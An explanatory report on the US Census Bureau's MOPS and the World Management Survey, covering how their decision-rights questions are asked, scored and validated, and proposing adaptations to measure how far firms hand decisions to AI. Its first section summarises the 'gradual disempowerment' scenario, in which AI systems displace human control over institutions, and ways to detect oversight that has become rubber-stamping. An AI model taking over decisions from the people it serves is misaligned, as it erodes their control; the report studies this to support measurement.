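# The Management and Organizational Practices Survey as a template for measuring AI decision rights

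## What the two surveys are and why anyone would extend them to AI

The Management and Organizational Practices Survey (MOPS) is a questionnaire that the US Census Bureau sends to American factories to learn how they manage their work. The World Management Survey (WMS) is an older academic project that gathers much the same information by telephone in about 35 countries. Both also cover how a company divides decisions between the plant and the head office, which its accounts leave out.

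A plant manager may be able to buy a $50,000 machine on her own signature but need head office's approval for a $500,000 one. A decision right is the power to settle a given kind of question without asking someone else first, so she holds one for the first purchase but not the second. Her approval threshold, the most she may spend without prior authorisation from above, lies somewhere between the two amounts. Statisticians call her factory an establishment, which is a single physical business location, and the central office of a company with several locations is its headquarters. Headquarters has delegated the smaller purchase to her, meaning that it has given her the right but can take it back, for example by cutting her threshold to $10,000 next year. Decentralization is the degree to which decision rights lie with the plant rather than headquarters. It can differ by subject, so the same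 manager may be free to choose whom she hires but have no say over prices.

In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. Suppose a finance director who signs for large purchases has approved every request for ten years and cannot tell a good lathe from a bad one. The director has formal authority, but the plant manager who picks the machine and writes the case for it has real authority. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI as an aid to managers' decisions, applies this distinction to software. According to the paper, a system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while a manager still signs.

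If that is right, it matters whether a method for recording how plants and headquarters share authority could also work for people and AI systems.

### Two surveys with one origin

Twenty-five years ago most evidence on management came from case studies, typically of a single organisation. The economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen wanted comparable data on thousands of firms. Work on the World Management Survey (WMS) began in 2002, according to *World Management Survey at 18* (Scur, Sadun and colleagues, 2021), a history by the project's own team. The first survey followed in 2004, jointly with the consulting firm McKinsey. Its design copied the way consultants interview a client's staff, as *International Data on Measuring Management Practices* explains.

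The interviewers are mostly business-school students. They telephone a middle manager, in manufacturing usually the plant manager, and talk for about 45 minutes in the manager's own language. They ask 18 open questions about management practices, so the manager can't pick the respectable answer from a list, and they score each answer from 1 to 5. Managers do not know that anyone is scoring them, and the interviewers do not know how well the firm performs. *The Management and Organizational Practices Survey (MOPS)* (Buffington, Foster and colleagues, 2016) describes this arrangement in its overview of the field. By 2021 the team had data on over 13,000 firms and 4,000 schools and hospitals. Between 40 and 50 percent of the firms it approaches usually agree to talk, which is high for a voluntary business survey. Scur and colleagues cite others with rates between 0.1 and 13 percent. The project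 leaves out firms with fewer than 50 employees.

The method's weakness is its price. An interview costs $300 to $500 because interviewers must be able to ask open questions, judge the replies on the spot and keep a busy manager on the line, and because every five interviewers need a supervisor who listens in and scores many of the same calls. At that price, 37,000 interviews would cost between $11 million and $18.5 million. The Census Bureau got about that many returns from its first MOPS for an estimated $1.5 million. That estimate comes from the *Supporting Statement* the bureau filed in 2010 with the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that clears federal questionnaires.

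The saving came from closed questions, which respondents answer by ticking boxes, so nobody has to interpret what they meant. Bloom and Van Reenen, joined by Erik Brynjolfsson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), formed a partnership with the Census Bureau, and the joint team started from the WMS and the Bureau's existing forms. The National Science Foundation paid for the researchers' part of the first wave, and the National Bureau of Economic Research gave administrative support. The Census Bureau already surveyed about 50,000 plants each year for its Annual Survey of Manufactures. MOPS went to these plants as a supplement to that survey, and the law requires them to answer.

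The Census Bureau has run MOPS for the reference years 2010, 2015 and 2021, which are the years that the answers describe. Buffington and colleagues give the figures for 2010. Buffington, Hennessy and Ohlmacher (2018) give the response rate for 2015 in *The Management and Organizational Practices Survey (MOPS)*, a later paper on collection and processing. The Census Bureau's *Methodology* covers 2021.

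| Reference year | Plants in the sample | Response rate | Way of answering | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | about 50,000 | 78% | paper or online | 37 |
| 2015 | about 50,000 | 70.9% | paper or online | 47 |
| 2021 | about 53,500 | 67.6% | online only | 48 |

The fall in the response rate looks steeper than it probably was. For 2010 the researchers counted every form that came back and left out of the reckoning the plants that the post office could not find. For 2015 the Bureau kept those plants in and counted only forms with answers to seven key questions. It applied the same seven-question rule in 2021, so the drop of about three points between the last two waves is the more trustworthy comparison. (Scur and colleagues give 85 percent for 2010. The Bureau's economists give 78, and theirs is the figure to prefer.)

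All seven key questions concern management practices, such as how many performance indicators the plant monitors and when it dismisses under-performers. A plant could leave every decision-rights question blank and still count as a respondent, so the published response rates are best read as an upper limit on the rates for those questions.

The 2021 sample also excluded about 187,000 small and medium-sized companies with a single location. It was drawn from a list of roughly 102,000 plants, made up of all plants belonging to multi-location companies and the large single-location plants. The exclusion matters little for a study of plants and headquarters, because a company with one site has no separate headquarters to defer to. It would matter more for a study of AI, because a workshop with thirty employees can hand its pricing or scheduling to software as readily as a large company can.

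The Bureau mails most of its surveys to a company's business address, often the headquarters, and the people who answer the Annual Survey of Manufactures are frequently controllers or accountants. This came up during cognitive testing, in which researchers study how trial respondents understand draft questions. For the 2010 and 2015 waves, the Bureau therefore mailed MOPS to each plant's physical address and, in multi-plant companies, marked the envelope for the "Plant Manager". About 40 percent of the variation in management practices across plants turned out to be between plants of the same company, which a single return from headquarters would have hidden.

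Since then, agencies and researchers in eleven other countries, including Germany, Japan, Mexico, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, have run similar surveys. Because others have reused the design so often, it is at least a plausible candidate for adaptation to AI.

### Why the Census Bureau wanted the data

Plants in the same industry differ widely and persistently in how much they produce from the same inputs. Economists had long suspected that management explained part of the difference, but they had little data to test this. In its request to the budget office, the U.S. Census Bureau said that the new data would let it quantify what a firm has built up in management and organization, in particular through "the use of decentralized decision rights" and larger spending on workforce skills. Decision rights were therefore part of the survey's stated purpose from the start. Under this reasoning,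 a way of sharing out decisions is an asset, somewhat like a machine, that a firm invests in and that may make it more productive.

According to the request, the Federal Reserve could use the results to forecast productivity growth, and officials could use them to judge programmes such as the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps manufacturers adopt better equipment and methods. The Bureau estimated that the survey would take each plant half an hour. It had invited public comment in September 2009 and received none.

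Every plant in the MOPS sample is also in the Annual Survey of Manufactures, so researchers can compare a plant's answers with its sales, payroll, employment and investment without asking for those figures again. This is a large advantage over a separate poll, and it would apply to any new question on the MOPS form.

The answers about decision rights have been less prominent than the survey's stated purpose might suggest. For 2015 the Bureau published official tables only for the 16 questions on management practices, which it uses to compute its structured management score, a number between 0 and 1. It put the answers about who decides what into files that researchers can use in its secure data centers once it has approved their project.

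### From counting AI users to asking who decides

The Census Bureau's most frequent figures on AI come from a different questionnaire, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and each business answers once every twelve weeks. The main question is whether the business used AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share answering yes stayed between 17 and 20 percent, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By the two weeks to October 4 it had reached 24.6 percent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the average over six rounds was about 41 percent, according to the software developer Simon Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Willison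 also reports that the form has called AI "Super Intelligence" since October 19, 2026, in line with an executive order.

These numbers depend a good deal on who is asked and how AI use is counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function around the turn of the year, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. Nine in ten of these executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

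Even a careful count of AI users lumps together very different arrangements. A bakery that uses a chatbot to polish its newsletter is a user, and so is a retailer whose software resets ten thousand prices a night without anyone looking. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes the general complaint that adoption figures do not separate uses of AI that add to people's control from uses that take it away.

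The worry behind that complaint is that people could gradually lose influence over decisions without anyone seizing it. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues described this in "Gradual Disempowerment" in January 2025. In their account, AI systems outperform human experts in one field after another, firms and states come to rely on the systems instead of people, and institutions that no longer need people gradually stop serving them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar shift inside companies, through small handovers that each save time or money. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, also includes the delegation of key decisions to AI in one of its risk categories. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that events would run so smoothly. He objects that the gradual scenarios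 contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and that they leave out the people who would notice, object and organise. He expects branching and reversals, and possibly serious social conflict, but leaves open how much authority has moved so far.

Part of this disagreement concerns facts that a repeated survey could record, such as whether firms that hand decisions to AI systems later take them back. If many do, that would give some support to Jedlička, and if they never do, to Kulveit and co-authors. MOPS suits this purpose because most questions in its first two waves covered both the reference year and five years earlier. Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's co-authors, has called for indicators of this kind in a follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, and worries about how to act on them without making the measure itself the target.

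Approval that has become a formality would be harder to detect with a questionnaire, because a manager who approves everything may sincerely report that she decides. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests detecting it by slipping in cases that the human overseer should object to and checking whether they do, which can't be done with a questionnaire.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a proposal to add a question on AI decision rights to MOPS, the WMS or any other official business survey, though some work comes close. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), an academic framework, uses the distinction between formal and real authority and lists things to measure, such as whether frontline workers may act on an AI recommendation themselves or whether the output goes to their supervisor. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a scheme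 for rating companies, includes a multiple-choice question on what fraction of a firm's recurring decisions AI recommends or makes, with answers ranging from none to more than 55 percent fully automated. Each answer specifies both a share of decisions and a kind of human check, so a firm where AI recommends 60 percent of decisions and a person approves every one has no answer that fits.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) asks only the companies that build the most advanced AI to disclose which go/no-go decisions they commit never to delegate to AI agents, how they keep the people who approve the agents' proposals from rubber-stamping them, and whether an agent has nonetheless made a decision reserved for people. MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR) has studied how companies that use AI agents divide decision rights, through 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine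 global companies. Interviews on that scale can show how executives think about the division, but not how common a given division is among firms.

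## How the decision-right questions are asked and scored

In the World Management Survey, the questions on decision rights come near the end of the call, after the manager has answered all 18 questions on management practices. The team puts the least controversial subject, how the shop floor runs, first. When the interviewer turns to authority, they first trace the chain of reporting from a shop-floor worker up to the chief executive. They then ask how the plant and the central headquarters ("CHQ" in the interviewers' script) divide decisions.

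### The interviewer's grid

The interviewer asks "what agreement would your plant need from CHQ" (central headquarters) to hire a full-time permanent shop-floor worker, then scores the reply from 1 to 5, as with the management questions. For three subjects, the World Management Survey's *2010 Manufacturing Survey Instrument* has a grid describing the answers that earn a 1, a 3 and a 5.

| Subject | Score 1 | Score 3 | Score 5 |
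|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring a permanent shop-floor worker | "No authority – even for replacement hires" | Headquarters must sign off, but agrees 80 to 90 percent of the time | "The plant has complete authority" |
| New products | Headquarters takes all decisions | Plant and headquarters decide jointly | The plant takes all decisions |
| Sales and marketing | All at headquarters | Plant and headquarters split the decisions | "The plant runs all sales and marketing" |

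Scores 2 and 4 have no descriptions, so interviewers have to judge when an answer falls between two described scores. *The Organization of Firms Across Countries* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) gives the example of a manager who says that hiring is his decision but that he needs sign-off from headquarters. The interviewer then asks how often headquarters gives it. The plant scores 4 if sign-off has "never been refused" and 3 if headquarters agrees about 80 percent of the time. If the interviewer had asked for a yes or no on whether the plant can hire without authority from headquarters, the manager would have had to say no in both cases.

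The follow-up question lets the interviewer score more than formal authority, since headquarters has the last word on paper in both plants. The interviewer is trying to measure what Aghion and Tirole called real authority. Bloom and colleagues use that phrase for the top of the scale and cite earlier theoretical work for the view that delegation inside firms is mostly informal, because the chief executive usually has to sign anyway. Delegation then depends on whether the chief executive can resist overruling the plant.

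But a record without refusals may mean either that headquarters defers to the plant or that the plant manager has learned what headquarters will accept and never asks for anything else. In the second case, headquarters has shaped every hire without turning one down, and the plant still scores 4. An interviewer could distinguish the two cases by asking which posts the manager wanted to fill and never requested, but the script does not include that question.

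Scoring of this kind requires interviewers to apply the scale in the same way. Interviewers for the 2006 wave trained for three days, including three exercises in which the whole group scored the same role-played interview and compared results. They also met for 90 minutes every Friday to settle questions of interpretation. Each completed 85 interviews on average, enough for researchers to estimate whether an interviewer tends to score high or low and remove that tendency from their analysis.

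The question on sales and marketing is less precise than the other two. The interviewer asks how much of it "is carried out at the plant level", which concerns where the work happens at least as much as who decides. A plant with ten salespeople who quote from a price list set by headquarters does a lot of selling but makes few of the decisions. This distinction matters for adapting the survey to AI, since software carries out many tasks under rules that people have set.

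The fourth subject has no scoring grid. The interviewer asks for the largest capital investment the plant could make without prior authorisation, and tells the manager to ignore form filling. If the answer is zero, the interviewer must ask whether the plant could buy even a new computer, and probe from there. Presumably some managers answer "nothing" because they are thinking of machine tools and forget small monthly purchases. The interviewer records the sum in national currency, and researchers convert it into dollars at purchasing power parity, an exchange rate adjusted for what money buys in each country. Large plants may have high limits merely because they are large, which is one reason *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2017), a study of how firms came through the recession of 2008 and 2009, takes size into account in its main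 comparisons.

Two further questions cover how far managers or workers decide who does which task and how fast the work goes. Both have the same five answers, ranging from managers making all the decisions to workers making all of them, and the question on pace adds a sixth, "Customer demand determines pace". This is the only option in the questions on authority under which nobody in the company decides, so it is the closest the survey comes to an answer like "the system decides". Aghion and colleagues leave the workers' share of decisions out of their main index and measure it separately.

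For the Stockholm plant of a Japanese group, Bloom and colleagues count the Tokyo office as headquarters. Where a company has several plants, they usually interview one and assume it represents the rest. Where headquarters and the plant share a site, they keep the company in the data unless the plant manager is also the chief executive, which happened in 4.9 percent of interviews. They compare the shared site to a university, where a head of department has some autonomy even though the dean works on the same campus.

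### The seven items on the Census form

The Census Bureau needed to collect the same information without an interviewer. Plant managers fill in MOPS on their own, and nobody asks them follow-up questions. According to Buffington and colleagues, the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development had already turned a dozen World Management Survey questions into closed ones in 2008 and 2009, but interviewers still asked them face to face.

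On the draft form of the *2015 Management and Organizational Practices Survey* that the U.S. Census Bureau filed with the budget office, the decision-right questions are items 17 to 23, which make up a section called "Organization." Each has two columns of boxes, one for 2010 and one for 2015.

Item 17 is a screening question: "Was the headquarters for this company at the same location as this establishment?" Only plants that tick yes for both 2010 and 2015 skip the remaining six items, so a plant whose headquarters moved in or away between those years must still answer them. A plant that ticks no also gives the state or country where its headquarters is.

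In item 18, the respondent marks where the plant's "decisions on hiring permanent full-time employees" were made. The options are only at the plant, only at headquarters, both, and "Other (please specify)".

Items 19 to 22 offer the same four answers. Item 19 is about giving an employee a pay increase of at least 10 percent, which excludes small yearly raises. Item 20 is about introducing new products, item 21 about product prices, and item 22 about advertising the plant's products.

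To measure the approval threshold, the Bureau asks in item 23 how much money the plant could use to buy a fixed or capital asset "without prior authorization from headquarters". The respondent marks one of five bands. The lowest is for sums below $1,000, the next three start at $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, and the highest starts at $1 million.

The telephone survey's sales and marketing question is partly about work rather than decisions. MOPS replaces it with separate questions about pricing and advertising decisions. It also adds a question about pay and widens the hiring question from shop-floor workers to all permanent full-time employees. The wider question is harder to answer for a plant that picks its own machine operators while headquarters picks its engineers. Such a plant will probably tick "both".

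The bands can hide large changes in a manager's authority. Each one starts at ten times the floor of the band below, so the item records only the order of magnitude of her limit. If the plant manager in the earlier example has a limit of $90,000 and headquarters cuts it to $10,000, she loses nearly nine-tenths of her spending authority but still ticks the third band. An interviewer for the World Management Survey would have written down both figures.

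All five location items cover where a decision is made, not who makes it. That works for comparing two sites, but it works badly when a pricing program that headquarters bought resets prices on a computer in the plant and nobody at either place looks at individual prices. The respondent could then reasonably tick any of the four boxes. In 2015, a respondent could at least have written under "Other (please specify)" that software sets the prices.

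Unlike the five location items, item 26 in the data section of the 2015 form asks who made a decision. It asks "who chose what type of data to collect at this establishment", and respondents mark all the answers that apply: managers at the plant, managers at headquarters or other plants, production workers, engineers, customers, and government regulations or agencies. Every plant answers it, because it comes after the questions that plants with headquarters on site skip. Researchers leave it out of the decentralization index, but its wording is closer to a question about people and AI systems than that of any location item.

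The U.S. Census Bureau shortened the section for 2021. According to *2021 Management and Organizational Practices Survey (MOPS)*, its request to the budget office for that wave, the Bureau combined the questions on where decisions are made into one table and removed the write-in answers and every question that asked respondents to think back five years. Respondents can therefore no longer report an arrangement that the listed answers leave out. The online form also hides questions that earlier answers have made irrelevant.

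The 2021 survey kept some recall questions in a shorter form. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions* for respondents describes the survey as covering practices in 2021 and 2019, but the Bureau's methodology limits the 2019 answers to "select questions" without listing them. Anyone adapting the items should therefore start from the 2021 questionnaire, which the Bureau points to on its *Information for Respondents* page, and check whether the table on decisions has a column for 2019.

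Aghion and colleagues used the recall columns to measure how decentralized American plants had been before the recession. MOPS did not exist then, so they took the answers that plants gave in the 2010 wave about 2005. Respondents' memories are imperfect, but without these answers the study's only American measure of decision rights from before the crisis would have been the World Management Survey's 2006 interviews, which covered far fewer plants.

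### Turning the answers into an index

The decentralization index combines a plant's answers into a single number. Aghion and colleagues build it in four steps from six MOPS items, leaving out the question about where headquarters is.

Each answer is first given a code. For the five location items, "only at headquarters" is 1, "both" is 2 and "only at this establishment" is 3. The approval threshold is coded from 1 for under $1,000 to 5 for $1 million or more. There is no code for "Other" because respondents in the 2010 wave are described as choosing among three locations.

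Next they standardise each item separately, because one item's codes go up to 5 and the others' only to 3. They replace each plant's code with a z-score, which is the code minus the average across all plants, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how far plants typically lie from that average).

z = (plant's code − average of all plants) / standard deviation

A z-score of 0 means the plant is average on the item, and a score of 1 means it has one standard deviation more local control than average. The third step is to average the plant's six z-scores. The final step is to standardise that average across plants, so that the index also has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

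For the World Management Survey they follow the same steps with four items. In earlier work with the same telephone data, Bloom and colleagues stop after the third step and use the average of the four z-scores. Standardising a second time lets researchers talk about firms one standard deviation apart, and it leaves every plant's rank the same.

### A fictional plant, scored by hand

A hypothetical plant casts pump housings for a company headquartered two states away. The plant manager makes hiring decisions alone. She and headquarters both help decide on pay rises of 10 percent or more. Headquarters alone decides on new products, prices and advertising. She can spend up to $60,000 on equipment without approval, which falls in the middle band.

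The quickest way to score her plant is to put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0 for headquarters, 1 for the plant and 0.5 for "both" or for the middle band. Her six answers become 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 and 0.5, which average 0.33. Suppose that all plants together average 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.20. Her plant's standardized score is then roughly −0.4, which means it is more centralized than average.

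That shortcut is reasonable, but it standardises only once, at the end, while the researchers standardise more than once. Here is the same plant scored with their procedure. The averages and standard deviations are also invented and describe the same imaginary set of plants.

| Item | Answer | Code | Average of all plants | Standard deviation | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | only here | 3 | 2.6 | 0.5 | +0.80 |
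| Pay rise of 10% or more | both | 2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.00 |
| New products | only headquarters | 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 | −1.00 |
| Pricing | only headquarters | 1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.75 |
| Advertising | only headquarters | 1 | 1.3 | 0.6 | −0.50 |
| Approval threshold | $10,000 to $99,999 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.0 | +0.50 |

The six z-scores add up to −0.95, so their average is about −0.16. Across all plants, these averages have a mean of 0 because each item's z-scores do. If the standard deviation of the averages is 0.6, dividing this plant's average by 0.6 gives a finished index of about −0.26.

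The two methods score the same plant at −0.4 and −0.26. The difference comes from hiring and the approval threshold, where the plant has more freedom than most. With all six items on the 0 to 1 scale, plants in the invented data differ less on these two than on pay, products or prices, so these two have less influence on the plants' ranking in a plain average. Standardising each item first gives all six equal influence.

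Giving every item equal weight can produce extreme scores for the few plants that differ from the rest on one item. Suppose 95 percent of plants hire locally and 5 percent leave hiring to headquarters. The average code is then 2.9 and the standard deviation about 0.44. A plant in the majority gets a z-score of +0.23 for hiring, and a plant in the minority gets −4.36. That single answer lowers the minority plant's six-item average by 0.73, more than the standard deviation in the example above. The same might happen at first with a question about letting AI systems decide on hires. If nearly every firm said no, the few that said yes would have extreme scores because of one answer.

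Standardising also makes the index relative. If headquarters everywhere took over some decisions and every plant's codes fell by the same amount, the averages would fall too and each plant's score would stay the same. Tracking a general shift of authority across waves requires applying the first wave's averages and standard deviations to later waves, or reporting the share of plants that tick each box. This matters for gradual disempowerment, where the fear is that everyone drifts in the same direction, because scores standardised separately in each wave could miss that drift.

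In the sample that Aghion and colleagues analysed, the American index has a mean of 0 by construction and a median of −0.17. More than half of the plants were therefore more centralized than the mean, which a smaller number of plants with a great deal of autonomy raised.

### Why the published management score is a different thing

The Census Bureau's structured management score comes from the same form and is easily confused with the index. The score is based on items 1 to 16, which cover monitoring, targets, bonuses, promotion and dismissal, but not the division of decisions between plant and headquarters.

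In the U.S. Census Bureau's 2021 scoring, the most structured answer to each question gets 1, the least structured gets 0, and the others are spaced evenly between them. For example, the first question asks what the plant does when a production problem arises, and it has four possible answers. A plant that only fixes the problem gets 1/3, one that also makes sure it won't recur gets 2/3, and one that has a process for anticipating such problems gets 1. A plant's score is the average over the questions it answered, at least 7 and at most 16. The score isn't standardised, so a 0.6 means the same whatever other plants do, unless the Bureau changes its rules. When respondents could mark several answers to one question, the Bureau averaged them for 2010, used the most structured one for 2015, and averaged them again for 2021.

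When a plant monitors no performance indicators, it skips the questions on how often managers review them, and the Bureau enters 0 for each, since a plant without indicators can't be reviewing them. Entering 0 would make no sense for the decision-right questions, which a plant skips when its headquarters is at the same location. Skipping them doesn't mean that headquarters makes every decision or that the plant does, so researchers leave these plants out of the index.

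The World Management Survey describes a 5 on a management question as best practice, whereas a 5 on the decision-right grid means only that the plant decides. Whether that helps the company depends on its circumstances, and economists who use the index are usually trying to find out when it does.

### What the answers leave out

The gate at item 17 removes the most plants. Of the 37,177 responses to the 2010 wave, about 20,000 came from plants with headquarters elsewhere, according to Aghion and colleagues. The other 17,000 or so skipped the section, so the survey did not record how authority is shared between, say, an owner and a production manager at the same site. (The researchers' sample then fell from 20,000 to 8,774, mostly because the annual survey that supplies sales figures changes its sample of plants every few years.) The telephone survey keeps many such companies, as its treatment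 of on-site headquarters shows. So the gate was the Bureau's choice, made to save respondents' time, and a version about AI systems could drop it.

The scoring also doesn't account for how often a decision comes up. Suppose a plant hires 200 people a year and launches a new product once every three years. If the plant handles hiring and headquarters handles new products, the codes are 3 and 1. If they swap, the codes are 1 and 3. The average is 2 both times, even though the plant goes from making nearly all of these decisions to making almost none. Software tends to take over frequent decisions, such as prices and schedules, so this omission would be a bigger problem in a survey about AI than in one about factories.

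The index also doesn't account for how much each decision matters to a plant. A foundry that sells its whole output to one carmaker has little to advertise, while the price in its yearly contract may settle whether it makes a profit, yet advertising and pricing each count for one-sixth of the index. The survey has no box for decisions that never arise, so the foundry's manager still has to tick a location for advertising, or "Other". Bloom and colleagues tested different weights for their four questions and analysed each question separately, which guards against a result that depends on the equal weights but doesn't supply the missing information about each decision's importance to a given plant.

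The answer "both" loses the most information. For example, the pump-housing plant and its headquarters could share the decision on pay rises in at least four ways. The plant manager might propose each rise and wait for approval. Headquarters might fix a range and let her choose within it. She might settle rises of up to 15 percent herself and pass larger ones to headquarters. Or the two might have to agree every time, so either could block a rise. All four arrangements score 2, exactly halfway between the plant and headquarters, though she decides most rises alone in the third and may never decide one in the first.

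In much of what people now call human oversight of AI, software proposes and a person approves, so the formal decider and the real one can easily differ. An interviewer can at least ask how often the person rejects a proposal. On the MOPS form, a plant manager whose proposals headquarters has never refused gives the same answer, "both", as one whose proposals it refuses half the time.

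## How far the answers can be trusted

The scoring rules depend on respondents understanding the questions and knowing the answers. Survey researchers often check this using a four-step model of answering that the psychologist Roger Tourangeau set out in 1984. A respondent must understand the question, recall the relevant facts or find them in records, judge whether those facts are complete enough, and fit an answer to the options offered.

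A respondent can go wrong at every step of answering the MOPS item on pay raises of at least 10 percent. Suppose the plant's controller, who runs its accounts, fills in the form. She may think the Bureau wants to know where a raise gets final approval, while a colleague would have thought of where it is first proposed. She may remember only one raise that large, and then has to judge whether it was typical. If the plant manager proposes raises and headquarters always agrees, she must choose between "both" and "only at this establishment", and may pick whichever sounds better.

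Answering a survey for an organisation adds difficulties. Pick and Brennan (2015) list these in *Findings and Recommendations from the Second Round of Cognitive Testing*, a Census Bureau report, before they discuss their interviews. Businesses rely on records more than on memory, different people know different things, the survey competes with their regular work, and often only a few employees may release company information.

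Company records often don't show who holds decision rights. A payroll file shows that an employee got a 12 percent raise, but not whether headquarters could have stopped it. Some companies keep a schedule of who may sign for what, but it describes only formal authority. A respondent who looks up the answer may therefore report formal authority, while one who answers from experience reports real authority.

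### What trial respondents misunderstood

Buffington and colleagues report that Census Bureau staff held 27 trial interviews in California, Chicago and Philadelphia before the 2010 wave. For the 2015 wave, staff held 18 interviews in June around Washington, Detroit and Houston to explore how people interpreted the new questions, then 14 in September and October around San Francisco and Boston to confirm that the revised wording worked. In June they met people from multi-site companies mostly at head office. In the autumn they interviewed people at the plants where they could. Six of the autumn interviews were with single-site businesses and eight were with plants belonging to larger companies.

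The screening question, which asks whether headquarters is at the same location as the plant, confused some respondents every time it was tested. In the interviews before 2010, and again in 2015, some thought the Bureau was asking whether headquarters had moved in the past five years. By the autumn most respondents understood the question, but a few still thought it was about a move, and a few others, at both single-site and multi-site businesses, did not understand "headquarters". Pick and Brennan recommended a separate question for each year. The Bureau kept both columns and only deleted the opening words "In 2010 and 2015".

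Someone at a branch plant who misreads the headquarters question as asking whether headquarters has stayed in the same place will tick yes for both years and skip all six decision-right items. Her plant is then left out of the decentralization index, even though the index describes plants like hers.

Two questions concern how much data managers have for making decisions and how much they use it. Some respondents were accountants and took "data" to mean financial data, unless the interviewer had first chatted with them about manufacturing. Pick and Brennan advised writing "operational data" if the Bureau meant that. The Bureau kept the old wording so that the 2015 answers would be comparable with those for 2010, though this left the misreading uncorrected. "Artificial intelligence" is at least as open to different interpretations, and the Bureau planned trial interviews on its AI questions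 before the next wave.

The draft item on who chose what data to collect put headquarters and the company's other plants in a single answer. A respondent at a plant of an international company objected that his plant competed with the others and did not take direction from them. Pick and Brennan suggested a separate box for headquarters, but the Bureau kept the two together and changed only the phrasing.

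The decision-right items have had less scrutiny. The 2015 interviews covered the new questions (the two on data and the screening question), so the items on hiring, pay, products, prices and advertising depend on the 27 interviews held before the 2010 wave. The written record of those interviews is incomplete because some changes were based on oral reports. It does show that the Bureau merged two boxes in the draft question on the approval threshold, one for plants that needed authorisation for every purchase and one for limits of $1 to $999, into "Under $1,000". A manager who may buy nothing therefore gives the same answer as one who may buy a $900 printer. For an AI system, the step from no spending authority to a little is probably the first one worth recording.

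The 2010 form also included a question about who prioritised or allocated tasks to production workers. Interviewees were unsure who counted as a worker, so the Bureau added the word "production". Buffington and colleagues report that the question still did badly in the field, and the Bureau dropped it for 2015. Other questions about who makes decisions, and not just where they are made, could have similar problems.

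### Who speaks for the plant

The Bureau addresses the survey to the plant manager, but someone else usually handles it. On the 2015 forms, only 13 percent of the contacts that plants named had the title of plant manager, and 10 percent were financial controllers, according to the online appendix to *What drives differences in Management Practices*, by Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Managers of all kinds, excluding chief executives, made up 53 percent of the contacts, and finance staff below the chief financial officer made up 23 percent.

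The respondents Pick and Brennan interviewed in the autumn of 2015 agreed that somebody in accounting at the plant, most likely the controller, would complete the form and ask a colleague in operations where necessary. They thought the new questions would take anywhere from 30 minutes to a whole day. One interviewee worked at a start-up that had filled in the Annual Survey of Manufactures even though it was not yet manufacturing anything, "so the Census wouldn't threaten us and leave us alone". A legal duty to answer raises the response rate but doesn't ensure careful answers.

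Who answers the survey matters especially for decision rights, because these are divided between the plant and headquarters. *Testing for Local Management Autonomy: A Question of Perception?* raises the general problem that a head office's reply to a questionnaire about company policy may represent only the view of whoever wrote it, not that of the organisation.

Headquarters and plant managers could easily give different but honest answers about local autonomy. Suppose headquarters turned down two of a plant's 40 requests last year. The finance director remembers the two refusals and reports that headquarters decides. The plant manager remembers the 38 approvals and reports that she decides. If plants tend to overstate their freedom and headquarters to understate it, an index that mixes their answers will partly measure who filled in the survey.

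MOPS does mix some answers from headquarters with those from plants, though probably not many. When the post office can't deliver a form to a plant of a multi-site company, the Bureau sends it to the company's administrative address, which is usually headquarters. In 2010, 2,248 of the 49,782 forms came back as undeliverable. The World Management Survey avoids this problem by interviewing plant managers by telephone, but that gives it only the plant managers' view.

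### When two people describe the same plant

The best evidence on error in MOPS comes from plants that answered the survey twice. In 2010 the Bureau mistakenly sent follow-up letters to some plants that had already replied, and at about 500 of them a different person filled in a second form. Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2019), in *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?*, used these pairs to measure how closely two people, such as a plant manager and a financial controller, agree about the same plant when they answer within three months of each other.

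The correlation between their two structured management scores was 0.55, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. To turn this into an estimate of error, the researchers treat each score as the plant's true score plus a random error, and assume that the two respondents' errors are unrelated. The correlation then equals the share of the variation that comes from real differences between plants:

correlation = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

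Before rounding, the correlation is 0.546, so about 45 percent of the variation in scores is error. As a second check, the researchers estimated how strongly output rises with the management score in the 500 plants. They then repeated the estimate using only the part of one respondent's score that the other's score could predict, which removes errors that the two don't share. The estimate roughly doubled, from 4.5 to 9.2, which implies that error makes up about 51 percent of the variation.

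Second telephone interviews with the same firms put measurement error at 49 percent of the variation in the World Management Survey's management score, compared with 45 percent for MOPS. That is a little surprising, since *International Data on Measuring Management Practices* concludes that open questions like the World Management Survey's get better answers than tick-boxes like those in MOPS. But the 45 percent may be too low, because if two managers both wrongly tick the respectable answer, the calculation counts their shared mistake as truth.

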